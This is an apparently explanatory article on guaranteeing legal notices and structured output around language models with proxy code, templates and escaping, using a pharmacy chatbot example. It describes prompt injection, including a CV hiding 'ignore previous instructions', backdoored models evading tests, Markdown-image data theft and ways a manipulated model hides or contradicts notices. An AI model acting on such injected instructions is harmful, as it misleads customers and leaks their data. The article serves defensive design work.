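# Enforcing required text and structure on language model outputs from outside the model: guarantees and limits compared with output filtering

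## Proxy layers, templates, filters and levels of trust

A large language model is a program that continues text piece by piece, and it can give different replies to the same question. Operators, the organisations that run services built on such models, often need every reply to include a legal notice, follow a layout that other software can read, or avoid certain subjects. They can write these requirements into the model's instructions, which a good model will mostly follow. They can also use ordinary software around the model to enforce them.

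A proxy layer is software that runs separately from the model and through which every request and reply passes. It can add wording to a reply, force the reply into a fixed structure, or inspect the reply and block it. The industry calls all such devices guardrails, although a line of code that appends a sentence deserves a very different degree of confidence from a second AI model that estimates whether a reply is dangerous.

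### A pharmacy assistant

Suppose a pharmacy chain offers customers an assistant on its website. The operator writes the layout of every reply in advance as a template, with fixed text that code inserts and slots that the model fills.

| Part of the reply | Who supplies it | What it may contain |
|---|---|---|
| Answer slot | The model | Any wording, up to 150 words |
| Urgency slot | The model | Exactly one of "self-care", "see a pharmacist" or "emergency" |
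| Notice | The proxy layer's code | Always "This assistant gives general information. It does not replace a pharmacist or a doctor." |

The model fills the answer slot with free text, limited only in length, and chooses one of three labels for the urgency slot. A schema, a machine-readable description of the fields a reply must have and the values each may take, would list the answer as a string of characters and the urgency as one of those three labels.

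A customer who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore back. A good reply advises against it because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. The reply carries the label "see a pharmacist" and ends with the notice.

### How the model produces a reply

Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, set out the procedure. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The new token joins the text, and the next step begins. If token *i* has score $z_i$, its probability is

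$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T*, the temperature, sets how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates.

In a simplified case where each label is a single token and no other tokens exist, the model might reach the urgency slot with scores of 2 for "see a pharmacist", 1 for "self-care" and 0 for "emergency". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Halving the temperature changes them to 87%, 12% and just under 2%. The wrong labels become rarer, but the formula never gives any of them a probability of exactly zero. Ruling out a token completely requires removing it before the draw. Constrained decoding does this at each step by removing every next token that could not lead to a reply of the required form.

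An operator might also avoid having the model write the notice because small per-token error rates compound. If the notice is 20 tokens long and the model produces each correct token with probability 0.999, the whole notice is correct about 98% of the time, and about one customer in fifty gets a flawed notice or none.

Removing the random draw does not make the model's output fully repeatable either. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the scores often vary between identical requests because providers process many customers' requests together and spread them over different hardware. When they repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks, the probabilities drifted around their averages. A reply that passed a test yesterday is therefore only weak evidence that the same request will pass today.

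### From the customer to the model and back

The warfarin question goes from the customer's browser to the proxy layer, where code may check it and reject it. If the question passes, the layer adds the operator's instructions, and perhaps some medicine leaflets for reference, and sends everything to the model's API, the interface through which programs call the model. The model generates an answer and an urgency label, which return to the layer. The layer can check, alter or block them. It then inserts them into the template, adds the notice and sends the result to the customer. Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues (2025) describe in *PLLuM* a proxy that handles requests this way for a family of Polish models.

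An operator has to decide when each check runs. LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail*, a documentation page for a widely used proxy, describes three options. A check that runs before the model call can rewrite the request. One that runs alongside the call saves time but can only block. One that runs after the model responds can rewrite the reply.

A proxy that filters requests may not filter replies. MuleSoft, a company that sells gateway software, lists a "Regex Prompt Guard" in its *Inbound Policies Directory* that checks only requests and blocks those matching forbidden patterns of characters. Other policies in the directory cover both directions, though each direction may need to be turned on separately. MuleSoft's *Azure Content Safety Policy*, which sends text to a Microsoft moderation service, has one setting for requests and another for replies. Even with both on, the policy does not moderate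 replies that are streamed to the customer as the model writes them.

According to MuleSoft's *Apply Model Proxy Policies*, the company's proxy for language models has three policies by default, which identify the client, run the proxy's core functions and route the request to a model. Operators have to add content checks themselves. MuleSoft classes the checks on replies as "inbound" policies. The proxy does not allow "outbound" policies, according to the same page, but in MuleSoft's *Outbound Policies Directory* that word refers to traffic between the gateway and the services behind it, and the policies there deal with matters such as credentials, logging and timeouts.

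### What reaches the layer

The layer usually receives little besides text, either complete or as a stream, and it may not receive everything the model wrote. Many current models produce reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which documents how to call Claude models with software made for OpenAI's models, notes that responses obtained this way omit the reasoning.

Token probabilities would be useful to a proxy, since a label chosen with a probability of 51%, against 49% for the alternative, deserves more suspicion than one chosen at 99% to 1%. Access to them depends on the provider. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) describes a range from no probabilities to the full distribution over the vocabulary, with the 20 most likely tokens as the usual maximum. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints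 they could reach returned probabilities for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

Access to token probabilities has been shrinking among the leading closed models. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that Claude never returned them, that Google's Gemini stopped with version 3.1 Pro, and that OpenAI's GPT was the only frontier family still returning them across several releases. OpenAI has narrowed access too. Its *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the relevant parameters unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have. Operators who run open models on their own machines have better access. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists serving software, including NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, that returns the probabilities when configured to do so.

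Reading a model's token probabilities also gives a proxy less control than changing them would. The proxy receives a list of the top 20 tokens only after one has been sampled. Constrained decoding has to act after the model scores the possible tokens and before one is sampled, inside the software that runs the model. A proxy in front of another company's model can therefore use it only if that company offers it as a feature.

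### Four things to guarantee

When an operator asks for "safe" or "compliant" replies, the request can mean any of four things.

Presence means that the reply contains the required words, such as the pharmacy's notice. Structure means that the reply has the right parts and each part holds a permitted value, which rules out "probably fine" in the urgency slot. Both properties depend only on the text, so a short program called a validator can check a finished reply for them against a precisely stated rule.

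A content requirement is that the reply be true, or at least harmless. A program that reads only the reply can't always check this. "You can take ibuprofen for your back" is sound advice for many adults but dangerous for a customer on warfarin. Reading the question as well helps only if the customer mentioned the warfarin. Operators therefore check content with an output filter, a component that assesses a reply's meaning and passes, blocks or alters it. Some filters match lists of words, and some are themselves trained models. A filter can err by passing a forbidden reply, which is a miss, or by stopping a permitted one, which is a false block. A check that makes neither error is an exact check.

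Effect is the demand that the reader respond as the operator hopes. In this case, the customer must read the notice, believe it, and go to the counter instead of the medicine cabinet. Whether that happens depends on the customer's eyesight, patience and past experience of notices. An operator can study effect by observing customers, but the proxy layer cannot enforce it.

A reply can meet some of the four and fail others. Suppose the model generates a reply telling the warfarin customer that ibuprofen is fine, with the label "self-care", and the layer adds the notice. The notice is present and the structure is correct, but the advice could put the customer in hospital. A reply can also give excellent advice and lack the notice.

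### How far to trust the model

How robust the layer must be depends on what the operator assumes about the model. The least demanding case is a trusted model, which tries to fill each slot as intended but may make mistakes. It might miss an interaction between two drugs, or mistake a customer's description of a heart attack for indigestion. These errors are unintentional, so testing on realistic questions gives a fair idea of how often they will occur.

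The second possibility is that somebody has manipulated the model through its input, usually by prompt injection, which means placing instructions in the input to divert the model from its task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to ignore previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The attack can work because the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one run of tokens and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls the injection indirect when it arrives in outside material like this, and direct when the user types it. At the pharmacy, a doctored leaflet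 among the reference documents could contain instructions to recommend one brand and label every case "self-care".

The most demanding assumption is that training has given the model aims of its own without the operator's knowledge. The closest documented case is the backdoor, which NIST describes as a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that a particular word or phrase later triggers. Researchers have shown that some backdoors persist through additional safety training. A backdoored model can behave impeccably in every test that lacks the trigger. A model with its own aims could do the same if it could tell tests from real customers.

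Manipulated models and models with aims of their own are both untrusted, since either may fill a slot against the operator's intent. NIST recommends treating models as untrusted components and designing the application so that hostile output does less damage. A designer can apply this by assuming that an adversary fills the answer slot and picks the urgency label, then checking which properties of the reply still hold.

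### Guarantees and success rates

A guarantee means that something holds in every case, given stated assumptions, while a success rate measures how often it held in the cases tried. Parameterised queries, for example, provide a guarantee against SQL injection, in which attackers type database commands into web forms. These queries send the command and the user's input separately, so the database cannot interpret any input as an instruction, as David C explains. He doubts that prompt injection will ever have such a remedy, and warns buyers against products that claim to "stop" it.

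Such products can only lower the rate at which attacks succeed. Shvetsova, Katalshov and Lee (2025), in *Innovative Guardrails for Generative AI*, built a gateway that filters both requests and replies, and measured an 82% fall in successful injection attacks on standard benchmarks. That is a large improvement, but it was measured only on the attacks in those benchmarks, and an attacker who is blocked will rephrase until something gets through.

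A filter that makes no errors on 1,000 randomly chosen replies could still, at the usual 95% confidence, have a true error rate as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 errors in a million replies. This bound assumes that future traffic will resemble the test, which is reasonable to hope for with a trusted model but much less so when an attacker is involved.

Guarantees fail differently, through their assumptions. MuleSoft's content safety policy normally rejects traffic when the moderation service breaks down, but an operator can switch it to "fail open", and then an outage lets everything through unmoderated. Anthropic's compatibility interface ignores a parameter called "strict", with which developers ask for tool calls that follow a schema. Most unsupported settings there produce no error message, so a developer could believe in a guarantee that was never in force. (Anthropic does offer one through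 its native interface.)

Every reply the customer receives will contain the pharmacy's notice if three assumptions hold: every reply leaves through the proxy layer, the layer's code adds the notice before sending, and no later software removes it. None of these assumptions concerns the model, so the guarantee holds even if the model is untrusted. However, any argument that the urgency label is *correct* must assume that the model judged the case well.

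## Adding required text in code after the model replies

An operator who wants the pharmacy's notice in every reply can have code add it, without ever including it in the model's input. After the model returns the answer and the urgency label, the proxy layer's code cuts the answer to 150 words if it is longer, puts both in the template, adds the notice below them and sends the result to the customer.

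Joining the pieces takes about one line of code. Leaving the label aside, let *p* be the fixed text before the answer, *r* whatever the model returned, and *s* the fixed text after it. The layer sends

$$\text{reply} = p + r + s$$

where the plus sign joins strings end to end. The result ends with *s* for every possible *r*. Nothing in that argument depends on what *r* contains, so it holds for sound advice, for an empty string, for a page of abuse, and for text that an attacker composed with full control of the model. Swapping in a better or worse model makes no difference to it either.

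Code that runs steps in the wrong order can still break the guarantee. If it appends the notice and then trims the result to a maximum length, it will cut the notice off every long reply. If it fills the template and then scans the finished text for placeholders again, it may act on placeholders that the model wrote. Some programmers add the notice only if the model's reply does not already contain it, so that customers never see it twice. The notice will then always be present, but the model may place it where readers are likely to miss it.

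### Where the notice can still go missing

The guarantee covers only what the layer sends. Suppose the pharmacy starts with a website and later adds a phone app, which a developer connects directly to the model provider's API. The app's customers get no notice, even though the layer is working correctly. Customers also miss the notice if a cache stores the model's raw answers and serves them directly to the next person who asks the same question. The operator can prevent the first problem by giving the provider's access key only to the layer, since a program without the key cannot call the model. Putting the cache behind the layer prevents the second, because stored answers then pass through the template like new ones.

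Software that handles the reply after the layer can also remove the text the layer added. A text-message service may cut long messages short, and a website widget may display only the answer field of a structured reply. The operator can guard against this by testing the text that appears on a customer's screen and by putting the notice at the top on channels that shorten messages. If the reply is streamed, the connection may drop before a notice at the end is sent.

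Errors have to go through the template too. When the provider's service times out, the web server may bypass the template and send its own page saying "Something went wrong". The model may return an empty reply, or the provider may report a refusal in a separate field and leave the text field blank. If every reply must carry the notice, the code has to handle each of these cases by putting a stock sentence in the answer slot, such as "I could not answer that. Please ask at the counter", choosing "see a pharmacist" as the label and sending the template as usual. The tidiest design has a single function that can write to the customer, and that function always adds the notice. If it crashes, the customer receives nothing, which is annoying but does not break the guarantee, because the guarantee covers only replies that are sent.

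### Choosing among prewritten replies

When the model writes free text in the middle of the template, code controls only the wording of the notice. Code can control the wording of the whole reply if the model only chooses among replies written in advance. For example, a pharmacist might write and number 60 replies. The model reads the customer's question and returns a number, and the code sends the matching reply with the notice added. If the model returns anything other than a whole number from 1 to 60, the code sends a default reply that directs the customer to the counter.

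This assistant can show customers only 61 texts, and the pharmacist can check them all before launch. An attacker who puts instructions in a leaflet cannot make the assistant recommend a brand that none of the 61 texts mentions, and the model cannot invent a dose.

The model can still pick the wrong text and send the customer who takes warfarin an accurate reply about back pain that the pharmacist wrote for people who take no other medicines. The pharmacist can reduce this danger by writing each reply so that it does little harm if the wrong person reads it, for instance by opening the back-pain reply with "If you take no other medicines".

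Prewritten replies cover fewer questions than free text does. A customer who takes warfarin, has a history of stomach ulcers and asks about a herbal gel will probably get the default reply. Many operators turned to language models because they wanted answers that nobody had written beforehand. An operator could use prewritten replies for dangerous subjects and free text for the rest, but would then need a way to recognise the dangerous subjects.

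### Leaving the notice to the model

Instead of adding the notice in code, a developer can ask for it in the model's instructions or, where the provider allows it, begin the model's reply with the notice. Researchers have mostly studied a weaker case, where models add a medical disclaimer without being asked, and they report rates from zero to nearly 100%.

For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) compiled 500 questions of the kind patients type into search engines, with 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. They added 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 pictures of skin conditions. Between February and April 2025, they submitted every item three times to each model that could handle it. They then searched the replies for explicit statements that the model was not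 a medical professional, and did not count advice to see a doctor.

On the text questions, the disclaimer rate was 26.3% for models released in 2022, 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models. All the testing took place in 2025, and the 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. On images, the reported average fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. The 1.05% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave disclaimers on 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. A plain average over the four 2025 models is about 10%, which is still a large decline but smaller than the one reported.

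Questions about medicines and drug interactions drew the fewest disclaimers of any category, 2.5% across all models and years. GPT-3.5 Turbo attached one to 80.7% of its mental health replies but only 0.3% of its replies about medicines, so the warfarin customer would almost never have seen one. The rate also fell between versions of GPT-4o, which gave disclaimers on 11.7% of mammograms in its May 2024 version, 1.7% in August and none in November. An operator whose software always called the latest version would have lost the disclaimer within six months without changing its own code.

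Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, reports what looks like the opposite result. Four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3) answered 227 real patient queries, which gave 908 replies. The only standing instruction was "You are a helpful assistant". GPT-4o then graded each reply on a five-point scale:

| Grade | Strongest safety message in the reply |
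|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A general disclaimer, such as "I am not a doctor" |
| 3 | Advice to see a professional if symptoms last or get worse |
| 4 | Advice to see a professional |
| 5 | Advice to see one urgently |

About 97% of the replies included some form of advice to see a professional, and fewer than 1% had neither a disclaimer nor a referral. Two doctors independently graded 240 of the replies, and GPT-4o's agreement with their grades ranged from moderate to substantial, depending on which model wrote the reply.

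The two studies mostly differ in what they counted. "You should make an appointment with your doctor" is grade 4 on Reis's scale but does not count as a disclaimer under Sharma and colleagues' definition. Both studies tested Grok 3. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers in its replies, while 89% of its replies in Reis's later study were explicit or urgent referrals. The queries also differed. Reis kept only those in which a patient described undiagnosed symptoms and wanted guidance, and these invite a referral. Reis's grade also records only the strongest message in each reply, so the results cannot show how many replies stated the model's own limits.

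Disclaimer rates vary just as widely in other studies. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, which covers hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy, GPT-4o gave disclaimers in 96.9% of replies. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, which covers low back pain and includes more recent models, disclaimers appeared in 82.8% of answers to text questions and 28% of answers that involved images. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate was 100% on text and zero on images.

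The prompt greatly affects how often a model adds cautionary statements. In *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations*, a study of answers about Kawasaki disease, one style of prompt produced them in 1.3% of replies from GPT-4o, 6.7% from Claude 3.5 and 20.0% from Gemini 1.5. Another style raised all three to around 70%. A direct instruction to end with a given notice would probably work much more often than that with a current model. But these studies show that an operator cannot rely on a model to add cautions unprompted, because the rate varies with the model version, the subject, the prompt and whether a picture is present.

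The researchers also accepted any wording that had the right meaning. Code always adds the exact fourteen words that the pharmacy's lawyers approved, which matters because a paraphrase may not satisfy a regulator.

### What the law asks for

Several laws now require chatbot operators to show users a notice. Whether fixed text satisfies these laws depends on what triggers the notice.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is the simplest case. Its transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm. Chatbot providers must ensure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* gives the example of starting the chat with the line "You are interacting with an AI system". Fixed text is sufficient because an operator who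 always shows the line doesn't have to judge whether the AI is "obvious".

It does have to be the right fixed text. According to Mondaq's *Time Running Out As AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, the Commission considers a disclosure buried in the terms and conditions inadequate on its own, and likewise a generic reference to an "assistant". The pharmacy's notice begins "This assistant gives general information" and never mentions AI. A European version would therefore need another line, and the layer would deliver a deficient notice with perfect reliability until somebody added it. (The guidelines are not binding, but regulators will presumably start from them.)

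Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that other software can detect. This marking requires no judgement about the conversation, but a visible sentence does not meet the requirement. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* explains that an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, gave systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

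New York's law on AI companions has applied since November 2025. It covers systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship with the user, according to The Indian Express' *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*, so a pharmacy assistant would normally fall outside it. Section 1702, in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though it is required there no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. Code can meet this requirement with fixed text and a timer, and an operator who adds the notice to every reply doesn't need the timer.

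Under Section 1701 (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025), operators must make reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and must then refer the user to a crisis service. Code can supply the wording of the referral, but something has to interpret the conversation first. Printing the hotline number in every reply would not comply, because the section also requires detection. The "reasonable efforts" standard seems to allow a detector that sometimes misses a case.

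The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which covers companion chatbots, has the same mix of requirements. It requires a notice that the chatbot is not human whenever a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and an operator can again comply by always showing the notice. If a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the operator must refer the user to a crisis service. Putting the referral in every reply would reach every user in crisis, but the statute also requires a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicidal content, and added text cannot prevent that. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. If an operator put one in every reply, this figure would just be the number of replies. The law exempts bots used only for customer service, which probably includes the pharmacy's.

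California's 2025 law requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. A second act, signed on 10 September 2026, deletes that rule. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to give child users a notice in language suited to a child and to repeat it "periodically" in long conversations. According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. California may therefore have no periodic notice for minors in the first half of 2027. Once the operator knows who is a child, the new notice needs only fixed text and a timer. Operators who do not want to determine which users are children may apply the children's protections to everyone.

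Some newer rules cannot be met by adding fixed text. New York has passed a further law, in force from 1 January 2027, that bars chatbots from flattering minors, claiming a personal relationship with them or presenting opinions to them as the chatbot's own. Adding a disclaimer below a flattering reply would leave the flattery in place. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) advises health companies to check whether the law covers their chatbots, because its definition extends well beyond companion apps, with conditional exclusions for some customer service tools.

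### A notice only for medical replies

Suppose the pharmacy's managers want the notice only on medical replies because it looks silly under a reply about opening hours. The code now needs a classifier, a program that sorts replies into medical and non-medical, to decide when to add the notice. The line that joins the strings is as reliable as before, but whenever the classifier mislabels a medical reply as non-medical, the customer gets medical advice without the notice.

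In a hypothetical set of 10,000 replies, 6,000 are medical, and a classifier misses 2% of the medical replies and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the operator adjusts the classifier to flag anything remotely medical, it might miss only 0.2% of the medical replies but wrongly flag 30% of the others.

| Rule for adding the notice | Medical replies without it | Other replies with it |
|---|---|---|
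| Always | 0 | 4,000 |
| When the classifier flags the reply | 120 | 200 |
| When the cautious classifier flags it | 12 | 1,200 |

The only setting of a fallible classifier that guarantees a zero in the middle column is the one that flags everything, which is the same as the first row. The managers have to decide how many missing notices they would accept in exchange for a tidier page. If the law requires the notice, the answer is probably none.

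The classifier will also miss some kinds of question more often than others. "What is the maximum dose of ibuprofen?" is easy to classify. It is harder to catch the medical question when a customer asks when the shop closes and whether it is fine to double up on tablets until then. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) point out that targeted warnings depend on first identifying the unsafe queries, and that this is nontrivial because contexts, users and intentions vary so much.

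Trust in the model matters here too. If the classifier reads the model's reply, an untrusted model can word medical advice to look like small talk. A classifier that reads only the customer's question avoids this, but it will miss medical advice given in reply to a nonmedical question. The simplest design has the model mark its own replies as medical or not, but then the model again controls whether the notice appears.

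Models match their caution to the case to some extent. In the study by Reis, more urgent queries tended to get stronger referrals, and in the study by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo gave disclaimers on 52% of the most suspicious mammograms, compared with 34% of mammograms overall. But the match is loose. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, which used ten invented cases, DeepSeek R1's answers were hardly any more likely to be potentially harmful in the cases where it gave the most disclaimers.

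The best argument for a conditional notice is that customers stop reading one they see every time, which is plausible but has little evidence behind it. Reis describes research on whether disclaimers change behaviour as inconclusive, and Bickmore and colleagues called for long-term studies of how reactions to warnings change with repetition. An operator who wants fewer notices can often find a trigger that code can evaluate without error, such as the first reply of each day or the page where the customer opened the chat. An operator who uses a classifier should at least have the code add the notice whenever the classifier crashes or takes too long.

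The code can also use the urgency label to decide when to add text. The pharmacy could have it add the emergency telephone number to every reply labelled "emergency", and all of those replies would then include the number. But a customer having a heart attack would not see it if the model had labelled the case "self-care".

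## How the model's free text can hide or contradict required text

Code can put the pharmacy's notice in every reply, but the model still writes the text above it. Suppose a doctored leaflet has manipulated the model, and the customer who takes warfarin asks again about ibuprofen. Each answer below is under 150 words, and the layer adds the notice correctly every time.

| Failure | What the model writes in the answer slot | What the customer sees |
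|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "Ibuprofen is fine. Our pharmacist has checked this, so ignore the notice below." | The notice, under a sentence that dismisses it |
| Imitation | "Ibuprofen is fine. Notice: a pharmacist has approved this reply." | Two notices that look equally official |
| Broken formatting | "Ibuprofen is fine." followed by `<!--` | The answer and no notice |
| Burial | "Ibuprofen is fine." followed by 200 blank lines | The answer, with the notice several screens further down |

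A trusted model can cause some of these failures by accident. For example, if the layer saves each reply in the conversation history with the notice at the end, the model may start writing its own version of the notice. Saving only the model's answers avoids this.

### Text that the browser treats as markup

A web page reaches the browser as one string that mixes text to display with markup, mostly tags in angle brackets that control how the text appears. The characters `<!--` open a comment, a note for programmers that browsers do not display. If the model's answer contains them, the browser hides everything up to the next end-of-comment marker, or up to the end of the page if there isn't one. The notice after the answer therefore reaches the customer's browser but does not appear on the screen.

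Harmless text can disappear in the same way. If the model writes `Take <number on the label> tablets`, the browser treats the words in angle brackets as an unknown tag and displays "Take tablets".

Web programmers faced this problem long before language models, because comment sections and search pages also put strangers' text into templates. In the worst case, called cross-site scripting, the stranger's text contains a program and the browser runs it as if the site's owner had written it. *Context-Sensitive Auto-Sanitization in Web Templating Languages Using Type Qualifiers* (Samuel, Saxena and Song, 2011) treats any text that fills a template's slots as possibly controlled by an attacker.

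The usual remedy is escaping, which means replacing each character that has a special meaning with a code that makes the browser display the character itself. In ordinary page text, `<` becomes `&lt;`, `>` becomes `&gt;` and `&` becomes `&amp;`. Here is the same answer with and without it:

| | Without escaping | With escaping |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | `Ask at the counter. <!--` | `Ask at the counter. <!--` |
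| Page the browser receives | `<p>Ask at the counter. <!--</p> <p>This assistant gives...</p>` | `<p>Ask at the counter. &lt;!--</p> <p>This assistant gives...</p>` |
| What the customer sees | Ask at the counter. | Ask at the counter. `<!--` and, below it, the full notice |

The stray characters look untidy, but the notice is visible again. This works for any answer because an escaped answer contains no `<`, and nothing in ordinary page text can open a tag or a comment without that character.

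The code has to escape the model's answer in the right order. It should replace ampersands first, or it will escape the ampersands in its own codes and customers will see `&lt;` on the screen instead of `<`. It should cut the answer to 150 words before escaping, since a later cut could split a code in half. It should also escape only the model's text, because escaping the finished page turns the template's own tags into visible text, a fault that Samuel and colleagues call over-sanitization.

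### Why each slot needs its own treatment

Suppose the pharmacy adds a "Read more" link to each reply and lets the model supply the address. If the address begins with "javascript:", the browser runs the rest of it as a program when the customer clicks. Escaping angle brackets does not prevent this, because such an address can be written without any character that escaping would change. This slot needs a different rule, such as accepting only addresses on the pharmacy's own website.

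Samuel and colleagues call the position of a slot its context, and they show how easily a programmer can misjudge it. Their example is a short template that displays a person's name beside a picture. The name appears once as visible text and once inside the picture's address, so it needs two different treatments. A second value sits at the start of the address when the name is blank and near the end otherwise, so its right treatment depends on which path the code takes.

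Their system chooses the function for each slot, instead of leaving the choice to the programmer. When the template is compiled, it works out the context of each slot and inserts the matching function. It forbids slots where no safe function exists. They built it into Closure Templates, which Google used for Gmail and Google Docs, and tested it on 1,035 existing templates without having to change any of them. On demanding benchmarks, it added between 3% and 9.6% to the running time, while working out the contexts for every page added between 78% and 510%.

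The guarantee holds only if all browsers interpret the template's fixed text the same way, the escaping functions are correct, and software outside the template uses the result only where the template's author intended.

Chat pages often violate the last of these because they pass replies through a converter for Markdown, a notation that uses asterisks for bold type and square brackets for links and images. HTML escaping doesn't change these characters, so a converter that runs afterwards will still turn the model's text into headings, links and images. A slot whose contents go through a Markdown converter is therefore a separate context that needs its own rule.

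### Separate areas for the model and the operator

Images are the most dangerous output a converter can build because browsers fetch them without waiting for a click. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, cites an attack on the web version of ChatGPT that used Markdown images to steal chat data. In attacks of this type, hidden instructions lead the model to write an image whose address points to the attacker's server and includes text from the conversation. When the browser requests the image, it sends that text to the attacker. At the pharmacy, the text could be a list of the customer's medicines, and the image could be a single transparent dot.

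Besides escaping text for each context, OWASP recommends a strict content security policy, which lists where the browser may load scripts and images from. If the pharmacy's policy allows images only from its own site, the browser won't fetch the attacker's image even when the converter has put it on the page.

In the safest design, the layer sends the answer, the label and the notice as separate fields, and the pharmacy's page draws each in its own area of the screen. The page inserts the answer with a browser function that treats everything as plain text. An operator who wants bulleted lists and bold type can allow those elements and discard everything else, including links, forms, scripts and images.

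Separate areas also make imitation much harder. If the real notice always appears in a coloured panel that the model's text cannot enter, a forged notice can only appear within the answer. The customer still has to know what the panel means. A blind customer whose software reads the page aloud can't see the colour, so the panel also needs a spoken heading. Text messages have no panels, so the pharmacy can send the notice as a separate message, but the model can still copy its wording.

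A few characters can disturb the display even after escaping, because they aren't markup. Some reverse the direction of the text that follows, which writers of Arabic and Hebrew sometimes need. Others are accents that can stack on one letter until they cover neighbouring lines. Displaying the answer in its own block keeps the reversal inside the block, and clipping the overflow keeps the accents from covering text outside it.

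Code can also keep the free text from burying the notice in most cases, if it limits characters and lines as well as words. A 150-word limit alone would allow 200 blank lines, which contain no words, or a single "word" of 10,000 letters. The page can also keep the notice outside the part that scrolls.

Operators can bury a notice through page design alone. According to the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, the medical summaries above Google's search results showed no disclaimer until users clicked "Show more". The disclaimer then appeared below all the additional advice, in smaller, lighter type.

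### Contradiction

With escaping and separate areas in place, the operator can guarantee that the customer's browser displays the notice word for word, whatever the model writes. But the model's text can still contradict the notice. Escaping would not change the sentence "Our pharmacist has checked this, so ignore the notice below", because it contains only ordinary letters and punctuation, and the customer would see it directly above the notice.

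A rule about characters cannot in general determine whether one text contradicts another, because that depends on what the texts mean. "I am the duty pharmacist", "You won't need to ask anyone else" and "The small print is for other people" all undermine the required notice, but they share almost no words. An answer can also undermine the notice without mentioning it, by giving a dose with complete confidence.

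*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) presented 15 invented chatbot conversations to 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland. One conversation included a reply of this kind, in which the chatbot tells a user with heartburn to ignore it because heartburn "is never dangerous", and then adds that its advice is no substitute for a professional opinion. About 77% of readers disagreed that the advice was accurate, and 89% would have sought a second opinion.

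The disclaimer probably did little to make people want a second opinion, since almost as many (88%) wanted one when an inaccurate reply about a rash carried no disclaimer. More people believed a less blatant error. When the chatbot attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration, 36% of readers thought the advice accurate. The study can't separate the effect of the disclaimers from that of the advice, because the conversations differed in several ways and everyone saw them in the same order.

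A lawsuit that Pennsylvania filed in May 2026 against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, concerns a similar conflict. The state alleges that bots presented as fictional characters claimed to be licensed medical professionals, including one named "Emilie" that claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist (Michigan Public, 2026). If the allegation is true, presenting the bots as fictional did not stop them from contradicting that presentation.

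Correct text elsewhere may not protect the operator either. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, describe the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information. The tribunal held the airline responsible even though another page of its website had the correct information.

The pharmacy can at least choose a notice that is harder to contradict. The current one says that the assistant does not replace a pharmacist, but a customer could believe that and still think a pharmacist had checked this particular reply. "A computer program wrote this answer and no pharmacist has checked it" would rule out that misreading. A manipulated model can still output the opposite claim, but the customer will then see two contradictory statements and have a reason to ask at the counter.

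### Whether readers notice, and what they do

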